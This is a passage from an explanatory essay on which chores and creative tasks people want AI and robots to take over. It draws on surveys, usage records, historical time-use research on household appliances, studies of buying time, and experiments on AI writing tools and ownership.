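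Another likely reason is that a chatbot could not finish the tasks these workers most wanted to hand over. Scheduling and record-keeping usually happen inside an employer's own systems. A chatbot without access to those systems can write a message about an appointment, but someone still has to put the appointment in the diary. Some workers aren't allowed to use AI. Anthropic found lawyers, accountants and healthcare workers in this position who expected to automate many tasks once the rules changed.

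A later survey avoids the problem of occupation size by measuring AI use for each task only among people who do that task. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that the share using AI was highest for designing computer systems or software (57%), followed by analysing data (46%), and lowest for maintaining records (25%). Yet record-keeping dominated the tasks that WORKBank's workers most wanted automated. The mismatch therefore seems real, although Epoch AI surveyed different people more than a year later.

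In the same survey, one in five respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis had moved to AI most often, for 7.1% of respondents, ahead of reading documents for work (5.7%) and record-keeping (5.3%). These figures reflect the wishes of the people who assigned the tasks, but the people who did them may have enjoyed the work or needed the pay.

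AI seldom does a whole task. It does so for 10% of workers who design systems or software and for fewer than 7% of workers on each of the other tasks. Workers saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six tasks took longer than before. Some workers may be doing these tasks more thoroughly, but others are probably spending more time on instructions and checking than they save.

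### Helping with a task or taking it over

People describe their use of AI as more collaborative than it appears in usage records. Of the professionals Anthropic interviewed in 2025, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. In records of Claude use, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation, and the rest were unclassified.

Anthropic offers several explanations. The people it interviewed may differ from Claude's usual users, or may use other companies' AI for different tasks. They may rework a text after the chat ends, which the chat records don't include. Or they may misjudge how much they contribute.

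The 65% is also a share of people, while the figure from the records is a share of conversations, so both could be right. Suppose the 65% who mainly use AI as a helper do so in 60% of their conversations, and the other 35% do so in 25% of theirs. If everyone has the same number of conversations, about 48% of all conversations will be augmentation, almost exactly the share in the records.

Anthropic's definition of automation adds to the difference. It includes what the company calls a feedback loop, such as when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Claude does all the editing, but the user might reasonably describe this as working on the email with Claude.

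Epoch AI's figures partly support the idea that people rework the text afterwards. Workers used only 6% of AI's output unchanged, but they used 66% with minor edits or none. A worker who changes a few words can truthfully say they revised a report that AI wrote. In the experiment by Draxler and colleagues, people who lightly edited an AI-written postcard still didn't feel that it was theirs.

More recent records are a little closer to what people say. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude for six months or more were much less likely than newer users to give it a task and leave it to work alone. That could mean people learn to stay involved, or that people who signed up early prefer to work that way.

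In a September 2025 report, Anthropic found that automation made up 77% of business uses when firms connected their own software directly to Claude, compared with about 50% of uses on its website. An engineer may set up such a system once and have it process thousands of documents, so these usage records don't reliably show what the employees who used to read the documents wanted.

How involved people are in a task varies with the AI product they use, even when the output is the same. According to Anthropic's June report, a typical blog post takes 13 rounds of discussion in an ordinary Claude chat but a single instruction in Claude Code, a tool designed mainly for programming. Some people no doubt choose Claude Code because they want less involvement, but it would be rash to infer how much someone likes writing from the number of rounds.

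### Robot vacuums, dishwashers and humanoids

Cleaning floors is among the tasks Americans most want robots to do, and robot vacuums have been on sale for years. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that in February 2026, 92% of American adults had a vacuum cleaner at home, but only 13% had one that uses AI to clean by itself. Pew gave Roomba and Shark robots as examples, so most owners of a robot vacuum should have known to count theirs.

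Household machines look much more popular in a Chinese survey of 1,333 young people, which China Youth Daily (2026) reported in *未来家务大都靠机器人？* (Will robots do most of the housework in future?). Of those surveyed, 89.4% had used smart devices for housework, most often for sweeping and mopping (53.6%), washing and drying clothes (52.7%), and washing dishes and other kitchen cleaning (38.1%). Cooking was less common (25.7%).

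These figures aren't comparable with Pew's because they include washer-dryers and dishwashers, and because people can use a machine without owning one. Almost three quarters of the respondents also lived in large, relatively wealthy cities, and only 1.1% lived in rural areas. Still, the order of tasks is similar to what Americans say they want from robots, with cleaning well ahead of cooking. That order also depends on which machines are on sale.

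In the Chinese survey, 72.5% thought that robots would do most housework in the future, though they didn't necessarily want this. Li Chunmei, who lives in Guangdong, told the newspaper that much of her housework now consists of assigning jobs to machines, which saves her a good deal of effort. But she still wants to take part. She uses an older washing machine because she can't intervene in the wash with a fully automatic one. She soaks the clothes the day before and starts the rest of the process by hand.

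Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely* reports that only 11% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in August 2025 said they were likely to buy a robot like Optimus, the humanoid that Tesla is developing. Another 73% said they were unlikely to, including 50% who were extremely unlikely. Some may have been reacting to Tesla, or to a product that wasn't yet on sale, and might answer differently about an unbranded machine that folds laundry.

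### Price, trust and privacy

By the formula for delegating, price alone can keep people from handing over chores. The humanoid Neo costs $500 a month. According to official American averages, a couple spends about 19 hours a month on laundry and cleaning up the kitchen. If they value each hour of free time at $20 and would pay another $5 an hour to avoid the unpleasantness, getting rid of both chores is worth $475 a month to them, $25 less than Neo costs.

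The couple would therefore lose $25 a month even if Neo did both chores perfectly and without supervision, which no robot can yet do. If they also spent three hours a month helping and correcting it, they would lose $85. A robot that also did the rest of the cleaning could easily be worth the money, and so could Neo for a large family or people with higher earnings. But this couple could turn Neo down because it isn't worth the money to them, even if they dislike laundry. ChatGPT, by contrast, has a free version, so saving a few minutes on an email is enough to make it worth trying.

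People who already own the machines seem to care more about performance than price. Of the 1,192 Chinese respondents who had used smart devices, 53.1% wanted them to handle more complex chores and 59.0% wanted them to work together across the whole home, while 25.3% wanted lower prices. The survey didn't ask people who couldn't afford a device, so this doesn't show that price is unimportant.

Trust affects both whether people buy a machine and how much they use it. Lan Qing, also interviewed by China Youth Daily, was disappointed by a robot vacuum and said one should at least reach every corner without getting stuck or lost. She would like a machine that takes in dirty clothes and returns them ready for the wardrobe. Li worried that more complicated machines would cost more to repair. Neither objected to automation itself, and a better machine might change their minds.

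A more capable household robot may not ease people's privacy concerns, because it may need to see more of the home to do more of the work. Wang Jiaming, who plans to buy a robot vacuum, worried that a household robot's camera might send information about her home to the cloud. She also hoped machines would reduce arguments over housework if she later lived with a partner.

People have similar worries about chatbots, which shows that obstacles remain even when a tool is free. In Pew Research Center's survey, 51% of American adults did not use chatbots. Of these, 54% cited concern about their personal information as a major reason for not using them, and 45% cited distrust of the answers. The most common major reason, cited by 60%, was lack of interest.

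### Which answers predict use

People's answers come closer to their behaviour when the question describes a real choice. YouGov found that 38% of Americans were interested in a household robot, and Altman Solon found 65%, but only 11% told Verasight they were likely to buy one. For cleaning floors, 18% of adults told YouGov they would choose a robot vacuum if price didn't matter, and Pew found that 13% have one. Those figures are fairly close, given that they come from different surveys and that buyers have to pay.

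For writing, people's answers to even a general question match their behavior reasonably well. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 52% of Americans said they would not consider having AI write an email to someone. Three months earlier, NORC found that 60% had never had AI write even a paragraph. Most people who are willing to use AI for writing can try it immediately, so what they say is less likely to differ from what they do.

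Use at home is also a better test of what people want than use at work, where an employer may require or forbid AI. A University of Iowa (2026) survey of 1,000 Americans found that, among those familiar with generative AI, more than half used it for personal activities and 35% used it at work. Personal use was more common even among full-time employees. Employers' demands therefore can't explain most of the spread of chatbots, though they may explain why a particular copywriter uses one for drafts.

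People sometimes use AI for help with tasks they are uncomfortable handing over to it. Americans told CBS News and YouGov that they were less comfortable with AI doing their taxes, but Anthropic reported that tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Many of these people may only have wanted a rule explained. If so, they still made the decisions and signed the return themselves, which would be consistent with the poll.

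What people want may also change as they get used to a tool. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that after six months, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count includes everything a person has ever tried. It would rise even if someone asked for one poem, disliked it and never asked again.

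Stated preferences are therefore most useful for comparing tasks that the same tool can do at about the same price. For example, they correctly suggest that people will use a chatbot more for revising a report than for writing a poem. They are a poor guide to whether someone will use a chatbot before a laundry robot, because chatbots are free and work today, while laundry robots cost thousands of dollars and still drop things. For the same reason, the popularity of chatbots isn't evidence that people wanted help with writing more than with the dishes, and the low sales expected for household robots at current prices won't be evidence that people like housework.

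## Whether automated chores leave more time for creative work

Maciejewska wanted machines to do the laundry and dishes so that she could do art and writing. A cheap robot that worked would free some time, but something else could easily fill it. When Claude interviewed its users, about one in nine named more time for family, hobbies and rest as their main wish. But in the study of household robots, the time an activity took was almost unrelated to how much people wanted it automated, so many may want to avoid unpleasant work rather than save time. Earlier household machines were supposed to do both, and historians have studied how people used the time.

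### What happened to the hours appliances saved

In *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan (1985) argues that modern American women spend as much time on housework as women did in colonial times. Machines mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants, while standards of cleanliness rose. In *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, she reports that the average housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week in the early twentieth century and about as much in 1980.

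Laundry is her clearest example. Electric equipment cut Mrs. Verett's time for one load by more than two thirds, but families with washing machines also washed more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to be washed, and teenagers began changing their underwear every day instead of every weekend. Cowan estimates that by the 1980s a housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. The average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. Many households had also stopped paying a laundress or a commercial laundry, much as Becker's men stopped going to the barber for a shave.

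Other machines created new work. Once many housewives had cars, grocers and bakers stopped delivering, and mothers began driving children who used to walk to school. Cowan quotes an expert who estimated in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

All this seems to contradict Greenwood and colleagues, whose figures show the average household's housework falling by 40 hours a week between 1900 and 1975. Ramey (2010), in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, used nearly every American time-use study since 1912 and reached a conclusion between the two. Unpaid household work by women of prime working age fell by six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 hours by 2005. Most of the later drop came between 1965 and 1975, after the main appliances had already spread, so appliances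 can't be the whole explanation.

The three accounts measure different things. Greenwood and colleagues count meals, laundry and cleaning for a whole household, Ramey counts each person's work and includes child care, and Cowan also includes housewives' shopping and driving. Even so, a drop of 40 hours is hard to reconcile with Ramey's figures unless other household work grew a great deal, or servants and relatives did much of the work in 1900.

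Cowan's and Ramey's findings are easier to reconcile. Ramey also finds that full-time housewives' hours fell only slightly before 1965, and Cowan reports that women with full-time jobs did about 35 hours of housework a week. Women's average housework hours could therefore have fallen because more women took jobs. If housewives did 55 hours and employed women did 35, the rise in married women's employment from about 25% in 1950 to 50% in 1980 would lower the average by about five hours, even if neither group did any less.

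Between 1900 and 2005, household work by women aged 25 to 54 fell by 18 hours a week, and their paid work rose by the same amount. Cowan thinks most of them took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances let them do both kinds of work without ruining their health. Men of the same age did 13 more hours of household work a week in 2005 than in 1900, according to Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). For men and women in this age group together, leisure was about the same in both years.

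Cooking and laundry took less time after the mid-1970s, but child care took more. Ramey attributes part of that increase to parents helping their children compete for places at good colleges. In Canada, where admissions are less competitive, child care time did not rise among college-educated parents.

Machines that do a whole chore might save more time than these appliances did. If a family with a washing machine washes clothes twice as often, it has twice as much to fold. If a robot also folds the clothes and puts them away without help, the family spends more money to meet higher standards of cleanliness, but no more time.

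### A forecast from 2020–21

In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much housework and care work machines could take over. Between September 2020 and June 2021, each expert estimated what percentage of the time people spend on each of 17 tasks could be automated in five and in ten years. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Fifty-seven of them did, which brought the estimates somewhat closer together.

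On average, the experts thought 27% of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year estimates ranged from 21% for physical child care to 59% for grocery shopping, and averaged 44% for housework and 28% for care. Estimates varied far more between experts than between tasks. The most pessimistic expert averaged 9% across all the tasks and the most optimistic 72%.

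British experts expected more automation than Japanese experts (42% compared with 36%). Experts from corporate laboratories and start-ups averaged 35%, below academics (40%) and people on the business side, such as investors (42%). Men expected more automation than women in Britain, but less than women in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert positions do hardly any housework and so see little demand for expensive machines to do it.

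The five-year forecast period ended between September 2025 and June 2026, and for physical chores the forecast looks too optimistic. Robot vacuums work, but no robot can yet reliably do the dishes or the laundry by itself. The forecast is hard to score exactly because the experts were asked to count any use of AI as automation, and the average gives grocery shopping as much weight as cleaning. The experts were also asked to judge only what was technically possible, but many considered what people would accept or could afford.

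Americans' time diaries don't yet show people saving time in the kitchen. People spent an average of 35 minutes a day on cooking and cleaning up in 2018, according to a table reprinted in Urban Resource Center's *American Time Use Survey*, and 43 minutes in 2025. They may be cooking more for reasons unrelated to automation, such as working from home. The ten-year forecast for 2030–31 could still be about right if robots keep improving as fast as they have since September.

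### Where an extra half hour would go

Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 34 minutes a day on housework (mainly cleaning and laundry) in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They averaged 310 minutes of leisure a day, including 157 minutes watching television.

The published table has no separate line for making art or writing, but the National Endowment for the Arts' *How Much Time Do Americans Spend on Arts Activities?* (2024) analyses the same survey for 2022–23. On a typical day, 1.7% of people did arts and crafts as a hobby, for an average of 141 minutes, and 0.5% wrote for personal interest, for an average of 83 minutes. Averaged over the whole population, the two activities together took 2.8 minutes a day.

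Suppose machines removed half an hour of housework a day, and people divided that time among leisure activities in the same proportions as now.

| Leisure activity | Minutes a day now | Share of the extra 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 157 | 15.2 |
| Socializing | 35 | 3.4 |
| Playing games | 24 | 2.3 |
| Sports and exercise | 22 | 2.2 |
| Reading | 16 | 1.6 |
| Arts, crafts and writing | 3 | 0.3 |
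| Other leisure | 53 | 5.1 |

People would spend about 16 more seconds a day on arts, crafts and writing, or an hour and 40 minutes more a year. The increase would be 27 seconds a day if it included all the time people spend playing or listening to music.

People might use extra time differently from the time they already have, but weekend figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) suggest it is reasonable to assume that they would still spend much of it watching television. People have 113 more minutes of leisure on weekend days and holidays than on weekdays, and they spend 56 of those minutes watching television and 29 socializing. Someone who is too tired to paint after work may still watch less television if a robot has already cleaned the kitchen, but the survey can't test that.

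The average is also a poor guide to people like Maciejewska, who already draw and write. In 2024, people who wrote for personal interest spent 95 minutes on it on the days they wrote, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Baubles, bangles, and beads* (2026). Half an hour a day adds up to three and a half hours a week, enough for two more such sessions. The complaint makes sense for a keen writer who lacks only time, even if most people would spend much of the half hour watching television.

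Creative hobbies have become more common without household robots. The share of people who write for personal interest on a typical day rose from 0.2% in 2009–11 to 0.5% in 2022–23, and the share who do arts and crafts rose from 1.0% to 1.7%. People aged 65 and over, who have more leisure time, average 178 minutes on the days they do arts and crafts, compared with 107 minutes for people aged 35 to 44.

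### Paying to save time

Free time can be worth having even if people don't use it for creative work. In 2017 the psychologist Ashley Whillans and colleagues published research on whether people are happier when they pay to avoid tasks they dislike. Behavioral Scientist's *To Promote Happiness, Choose Time Over Money* describes their experiment with 60 working adults in Vancouver. Participants got $40 one weekend to spend in any way that would save them time, and $40 on another weekend to spend on a material thing, such as books or clothes. They were happier on average after the time-saving purchase, which the researchers attributed to their feeling less short of time.

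The experiment compared saving time only with buying things and measured people's mood soon afterwards, so it doesn't show whether they would have been just as happy with a concert ticket, or whether the effect would last through months of having a cleaner. Few people seem to think of buying time without a prompt. When the researchers asked 98 working adults how they would spend a $40 windfall, only 2% chose something that would save time, according to Medical Xpress' *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness* (2017).

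Later evidence is weaker. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, analysed a survey of 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan with one company. The 47% who paid to save time in a typical month were happier than the rest, but by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for income, age and gender, but it was not statistically significant within any income bracket. It may also arise because happier people are more willing to spend money on themselves.

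A much larger experiment did not find the expected benefit. Whillans and West (2022), in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, studied 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, a poor settlement near Nairobi, who did about 40 hours of unpaid work a week on top of their jobs. For three weeks, some received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, some the same value in cash, and others nothing.

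The women reported that the vouchers reduced their burden of unpaid work. But well-being, stress and conflict at home improved by similar amounts in all three groups, including the one that received nothing. The well-being results were about 41 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. The pandemic ended the trial early, and it was not an exact repeat of the Vancouver experiment, since these women earned only a dollar or two a day. Still, the trial is strong evidence against assuming that relief from housework makes everyone happier.

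Guilt may be one reason that buying time doesn't always help. *Exchanging cents for seconds* (2017), a University of British Columbia thesis, found that guilt can undermine the benefits. Someone who feels guilty about paying another person to scrub the bathroom might feel better about using a robot.

### Who would gain

Automation could save women more time than men, because women average 49 minutes of housework a day and men average 18. Halving everyone's housework would save women about 24 minutes a day and men 9. Women also have 49 minutes less leisure a day than men, and this gap would shrink by nearly a third if everyone kept the saved time as leisure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *40% of time spent on chores could be automated within 10 years* says automating chores could make homes more equal, especially in Japan, where men spend 18% as much time on domestic tasks as women.

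Automating chores might give parents of young children less free time than they need. Employed Americans who live with a child under six have 3.2 hours of leisure a day, compared with 4.5 hours for those without children at home. A laundry robot would help these parents, but much of their time goes to child care, which the experts in the forecast thought especially hard to automate.

Many people won't be able to pay to have their chores automated. In Kibera, having someone else wash one load of laundry costs more than three times the average daily wage. Even in households that can afford a machine, who controls the money affects whether they buy one. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite research from Japan in which women with higher incomes were more likely to have a dishwasher, while men's incomes made no difference. The same pattern did not appear for air conditioners or computers, which suggests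 that some households could have afforded a dishwasher earlier but left the decision to someone who rarely washed up.

Domestic workers could lose their income. Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that automation could reduce demand for cleaners and carers in ageing countries, and so reduce opportunities for migrants from poorer countries. Laundresses lost their paid work when the housewives who had employed them got electric washing machines and did the laundry themselves, unpaid. The remotely steered robot housekeeper in San Francisco still provides paid work for its operator, but perhaps only until such robots can work alone.

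## How the preference shapes the design of AI tools

How a tool divides work with its user also affects whether it frees people for the work they like. For chores, the findings so far suggest a tool that takes over the whole task, needs little attention and makes its mistakes easy to find. For expressive work, they suggest a tool that lets the person start, offers suggestions they can refuse and changes only the parts they choose. The evidence for the first design comes mostly from surveys about hypothetical AI. Researchers have tested parts of the second with real tools, with mixed results.

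### Chores and pointless tasks

Ghia and colleagues asked workers what an AI should be like for each of their tasks, using pairs of opposite traits such as practical and imaginative. They compared the third of tasks that felt most pointless with the third that felt least pointless. For the most pointless tasks, workers leaned more towards an AI that is fast, simple, practical, decisive and rule-following. They gave less weight to explanations, flexibility and extreme precision, but still valued politeness and empathy.

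These answers support a tool that does the task with little user input, but they are a poor reason to leave out checks, because a task that feels pointless can still matter. The better solution is to make checking quick. For example, if a freelancer gives a program 200 receipts and it lists the six it could not match to a payment, the freelancer only has to check those six, as long as the program rarely matches a receipt to the wrong payment.

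As a further safeguard, Ghia and colleagues suggest that employers treat it as a sign of a fault if workers often override an AI on a task that should need little human involvement. The study did not test an AI with the traits workers asked for, so it can't show whether they would be happy with one.

### What workers want and what developers plan

Ranjit and colleagues compared the traits that 202 workers wanted in an AI system with the traits that 197 developers would give it, for the same set of tasks. Both groups used 12 five-point scales, each running between two opposite traits. The researchers again used GPT-4o to extend the ratings to 19 sectors. They counted a gap between workers and developers in a sector if it was statistically significant and averaged at least half a point.

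| Workers leaned towards | Developers leaned towards | Sectors with a gap | Average gap in those sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Polite | 16 | 1.62 |
| Tolerant | Strict | 5 | 0.89 |
| Practical | Imaginative | 2 | 0.85 |
| Flexible | Determined | 9 | 0.74 |

The gap over politeness is the best supported. It appears in most sectors, and Ranjit and colleagues found almost the same pattern using only human ratings of the original 171 tasks. They give the example of a production engineer who looks up a fault and gets long, polite paragraphs instead of a short checklist. Because the scale made people weigh politeness against directness, the engineer may have nothing against politeness itself.

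The gap over imagination was limited to two sectors, apparently production and transportation, where people do things like monitor a power plant or count vehicles in traffic. It is therefore weak evidence of whether an illustrator wants an imaginative tool. The gap between the two groups over strictness was widest in social services and education, where exceptions are common. A teacher, for example, may want to accept late coursework without having to work around the software.

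Most of the developers were software, data, IT or AI engineers recruited through Prolific, and some may never have designed an AI assistant for anyone else's job. The survey is good evidence that engineers and other workers imagine different assistants, but weaker evidence that companies build the wrong ones.

No single set of traits would suit all of a worker's tasks. Workers generally preferred a tolerant AI, but they leaned more towards a rule-following one when a task felt pointless. For example, a teacher may want an AI to be flexible about late essays but to follow the rules strictly when filing attendance forms. Workers and developers agreed that a system should adapt to its user.

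### Who starts, and how much the tool suggests

Writing tools can leave the person in charge by keeping suggestions short and offering them only on request. Writers in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) said both features made them feel in control. *AnchoredAI* (2025) found that writers felt more agency and ownership when the AI attached its comments to particular passages. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites research suggesting that whole paragraphs from an AI may improve a text but make it feel less like the writer's own.

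But short suggestions don't fully protect writers' sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested an editor that suggested one sentence at a time, and only when the writer pressed a button. The 176 participants each wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. On a seven-point scale, people felt 1.03 points less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and 0.85 points less of the cover letter. Both AI-assisted tasks took about 0.9 points less effort than the email. Raters judged the proposals slightly worse than the emails, but found no significant difference between the cover letters and the emails.

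Part of the drop may come from the type of text, since nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter without AI. But accepted suggestions supplied nearly a third of the words, so many short suggestions can add up to a large contribution. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving short suggestions on request, but everyone who had AI help got it in this form, so the experiment can't show that short suggestions work better than a complete draft.

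It did randomize one feature, whether the AI imitated the participant's own writing style. The half who supplied a writing sample for the AI to imitate felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others, even though they accepted more of the AI's words. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) concluded instead that personalized AI undermines writers' autonomy and ownership. The results may differ because the tool in the 2026 study could write a whole paragraph answering a counterargument, and so supplied some of the thinking as well as the wording. Designers can't yet count on personalization to make a text feel like the writer's own.

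Findings about who should write the first draft also conflict. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool for people who write supportive messages in online mental health communities. They felt most secure in their ownership of a reply when they wrote it first and then had the AI improve it. But most participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) had the AI write a first draft, edited it, and still felt ownership and satisfaction. Both findings rely on self-reports, and people who choose to start from an AI draft may be those who mind it least.

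A tool can also get people to put more of their own thinking into their prompts. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) supports this approach and cites research in which people felt more ownership of a text when they worked the AI's suggestions into it by hand. Both methods take more of the writer's time, which would be a drawback in a tool for chores.

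In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided self-selection by assigning people to a role. Each short story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. People did every stage for some stories, GPT-4 Turbo did every stage for others, and for the rest, people had one role and the AI did the other work. The experiment produced 427 story versions, with contributions from 333 people.

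Independent raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. But all-AI stories written from the same prompt were far more alike, averaging 0.19 on a measure of variety where 0 means identical, compared with 0.53 for the all-human stories. Variety was 0.36 when people only planned the story, 0.28 when they only wrote the draft, and 0.21 when they only reviewed it. None of these three mixed groups scored significantly lower for creativity than the all-AI stories.

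Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best single role for a person because it adds variety without a clear loss of creativity. For people who write for pleasure, the more important result may be that participants enjoyed writing a draft more than reviewing one. A tool that writes everything and asks for comments leaves its user with the job participants enjoyed less. However, the participants were paid strangers who each worked on one stage, and the study used GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than today's models. A novelist with their own story might find planning alone far less satisfying.

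An AI can also ask writers questions instead of suggesting text. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people spend at least 15 minutes writing either a letter of thanks or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. One version of the AI asked a question when the writer hadn't typed for 20 seconds, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby. The other suggested how to continue the sentence when the writer paused for about one second.

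People who got questions credited more of the text to themselves on a slider between "me" and the AI, though a separate ownership scale showed no difference. They were also more likely to say the help made them think deeply. But people who got suggested wording rated the tool higher, and their positive feelings rose more. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the questions, because 16% of the people assigned to get them mentioned error messages or an assistant that was unavailable or never appeared.

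People who accepted a larger share of the wording a tool offered them tended to like the tool more and to feel less ownership of the text. A company that judges its writing tool by satisfaction or accepted suggestions could therefore see those measures keep improving while users do less of the writing themselves.

### Finished drafts and technical steps

Existing products divide creative work between people and software in different ways. Mantia (2024), in *What Do We Want Computers to Do?*, sorts them into three groups. The first group assists someone who is still working, as a spell checker does for a writer. The second repeats edits that a person has already worked out, as Photoshop Actions can do on a batch of photographs. The third, which includes Midjourney and ChatGPT, generates a picture or text from a description. Mantia calls the second group automation, a narrower use of the word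 than usual because the person has to design or perform the task once.

Mantia welcomes the first two and objects to the third, including the bedtime stories that Apple's software could write in a 2024 demonstration. The line between them is not always clear. Mantia suggests predictive text may count as generation, although someone who accepts one predicted word has still written nearly the whole message. Musicians use software that splits a song into its parts far more than they use AI to generate songs, even though the splitting software does a whole technical step for them. So how much work a tool takes over matters less than whether the user cares about that part of the work.

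In 2024, the company behind the drawing app Procreate refused to offer generative AI. This gives artists who object to the technology a simple reason to choose the app, and they don't have to wonder which features to turn off. The app is less useful to an illustrator who would happily generate a background to spend longer on the faces.

A general chatbot is at the other extreme, because it usually returns a complete draft when someone asks for a speech or a story. It can also ask questions or criticize a paragraph, but the user has to think to ask for that. A complete draft is convenient for a complaint to a landlord but less suitable for a poem.

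*PaintCopilot* (2026) presents an experimental painting app that works between these extremes. Its AI adds brushstrokes to an unfinished picture, and the artist can interrupt it or paint over them. Ten people aged 23 to 28 used the app for two weeks. One contrasted it with tools that produce a complete result, which the artist then has to revise. But participants' ratings of ownership averaged only 4.30 out of 7 and varied widely, and the study did not compare the app with another tool. Five participants thought they would use it in their regular work, and three thought they would not.

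### Humanoids or single-purpose robots

Makers of household robots face a similar choice between one machine for everything and a separate one for each chore. For *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak showed 76 people in the United States and Britain pictures of both kinds helping an older person with eight tasks.

In the first of two studies, 25 of 40 people preferred a specialized robot for vacuuming and eight preferred a humanoid. For laundry, 16 preferred the humanoid, 12 preferred the specialized robot, eight would accept either, and four would accept neither. For the house as a whole, 18 wanted several specialized robots, 15 wanted one humanoid, and seven had no preference. In the second study, 58% of the 36 participants ranked specialized robots first.

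Across two studies by Radka and colleagues, about 39 people preferred specialized robots overall and 28 preferred humanoids. The researchers conclude that people generally prefer specialized robots, but the difference could be due to chance. The differences between tasks are more informative. Specialized machines did best where people can already buy one, such as a robot vacuum or a stairlift. For laundry, the picture showed a speculative robot arm, so people may have doubted that it could do the job.

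Participants also had to imagine that the robots were thoroughly tested and officially approved, and a picture can't convey what it is like to have a large metal machine in the kitchen. The researchers separately asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would want a humanoid's help with everyday tasks, and all six said no.

For now, a sensible design would use a specialized machine wherever one works well. A humanoid robot would be most useful for the jobs between machines, such as carrying clothes from the dryer to the wardrobe.

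### A tool for a wedding speech

Suppose a man has to give a speech at his sister's wedding. A designer who sees the speech as a chore would build a quite different tool from one who sees it as expressive work.

| | As a chore | As expressive work |
|---|---|---|
| Start | He enters names, a time limit, one story and any subjects to avoid | He writes down what he remembers and wants to say |
| Main help | The tool writes a complete speech | The tool asks questions and comments on passages he selects |
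| New wording | Throughout the speech | One sentence at a time, when he asks |
| Checking | The tool marks every claim that he did not supply | The tool marks its own words until he accepts or deletes them |
| End | He corrects the facts | He reads the speech aloud and changes what doesn't sound like him |

Suppose writing the speech himself would take four hours, and using the first tool would take half an hour. He values a free hour at $20, would pay another $5 an hour to avoid writing, and pays $1 for the tool. By the formula for delegating, he saves $70 worth of time and avoids $20 worth of unpleasantness. After paying for the tool he gains $89, before subtracting any loss because the speech is not his own.

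That last loss could easily be larger than $89. British participants judged people harshly for using AI to write wedding speeches, among other tasks. Even if writing the speech is a chore for him, his sister may see it as personal expression and care a great deal whether he wrote it. Even the first tool should therefore require a real story from him and must not invent one.

The second tool might save only an hour, and the evidence for each of its features is modest. The closest comparison is the gratitude letters, which also express appreciation to a particular person. But on the ownership slider, questions had a clear advantage only for private reflections, not for letters. One letter writer found the suggested wording "more fake and inauthentic", while others liked how it matched the emotion of their draft. The tool could reasonably ask questions first and let him request wording if he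 gets stuck.

### Letting the user set the level of help

A designer who classifies whole activities as either work to automate or work to keep will often be wrong, because people differ. In the WORKBank survey, people who rated the same task disagreed widely about automating it. In the incentives study, most participants were happy to edit an AI draft, but one wrote, "I severely object to using AI in creative writing, as a novelist myself."

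People also change their minds about what help they want as they work. Early in a painting, nine of the ten people who tried *PaintCopilot* mostly used a brush that adjusts each new stroke. Later, participants' choices varied among several kinds of help, and two used none in the final stage. One participant welcomed unexpected suggestions while exploring ideas but found the app a poor match for anime-style drawing, which needs exact outlines. Another stopped the AI when it covered facial details they had drawn. The man with the wedding speech might likewise start with the quick version, remember a story about his sister, and decide to write the rest himself.

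AI tools can accommodate this preference by letting users set the level of help and change it at any time. Writers in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) wanted suggestions they could ignore, the final say, and switches that turn AI on or off for a whole document or one part of it. Ranjit and colleagues propose similar controls for work software. Workers could write down two or three ideas before the AI drafts anything, turn it off for brainstorming but on for formatting, or tick a box labeled "I want to do this part myself". These are proposals for researchers and developers to test, and the survey did not show that they work.

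Settings also take time and attention, so they are most useful for long pieces of work. Someone who wants to finish an expense claim quickly doesn't want to choose between five kinds of assistance first. A tool still needs sensible defaults, which can be based on the distinction between chores and expressive work as long as users can easily override them.

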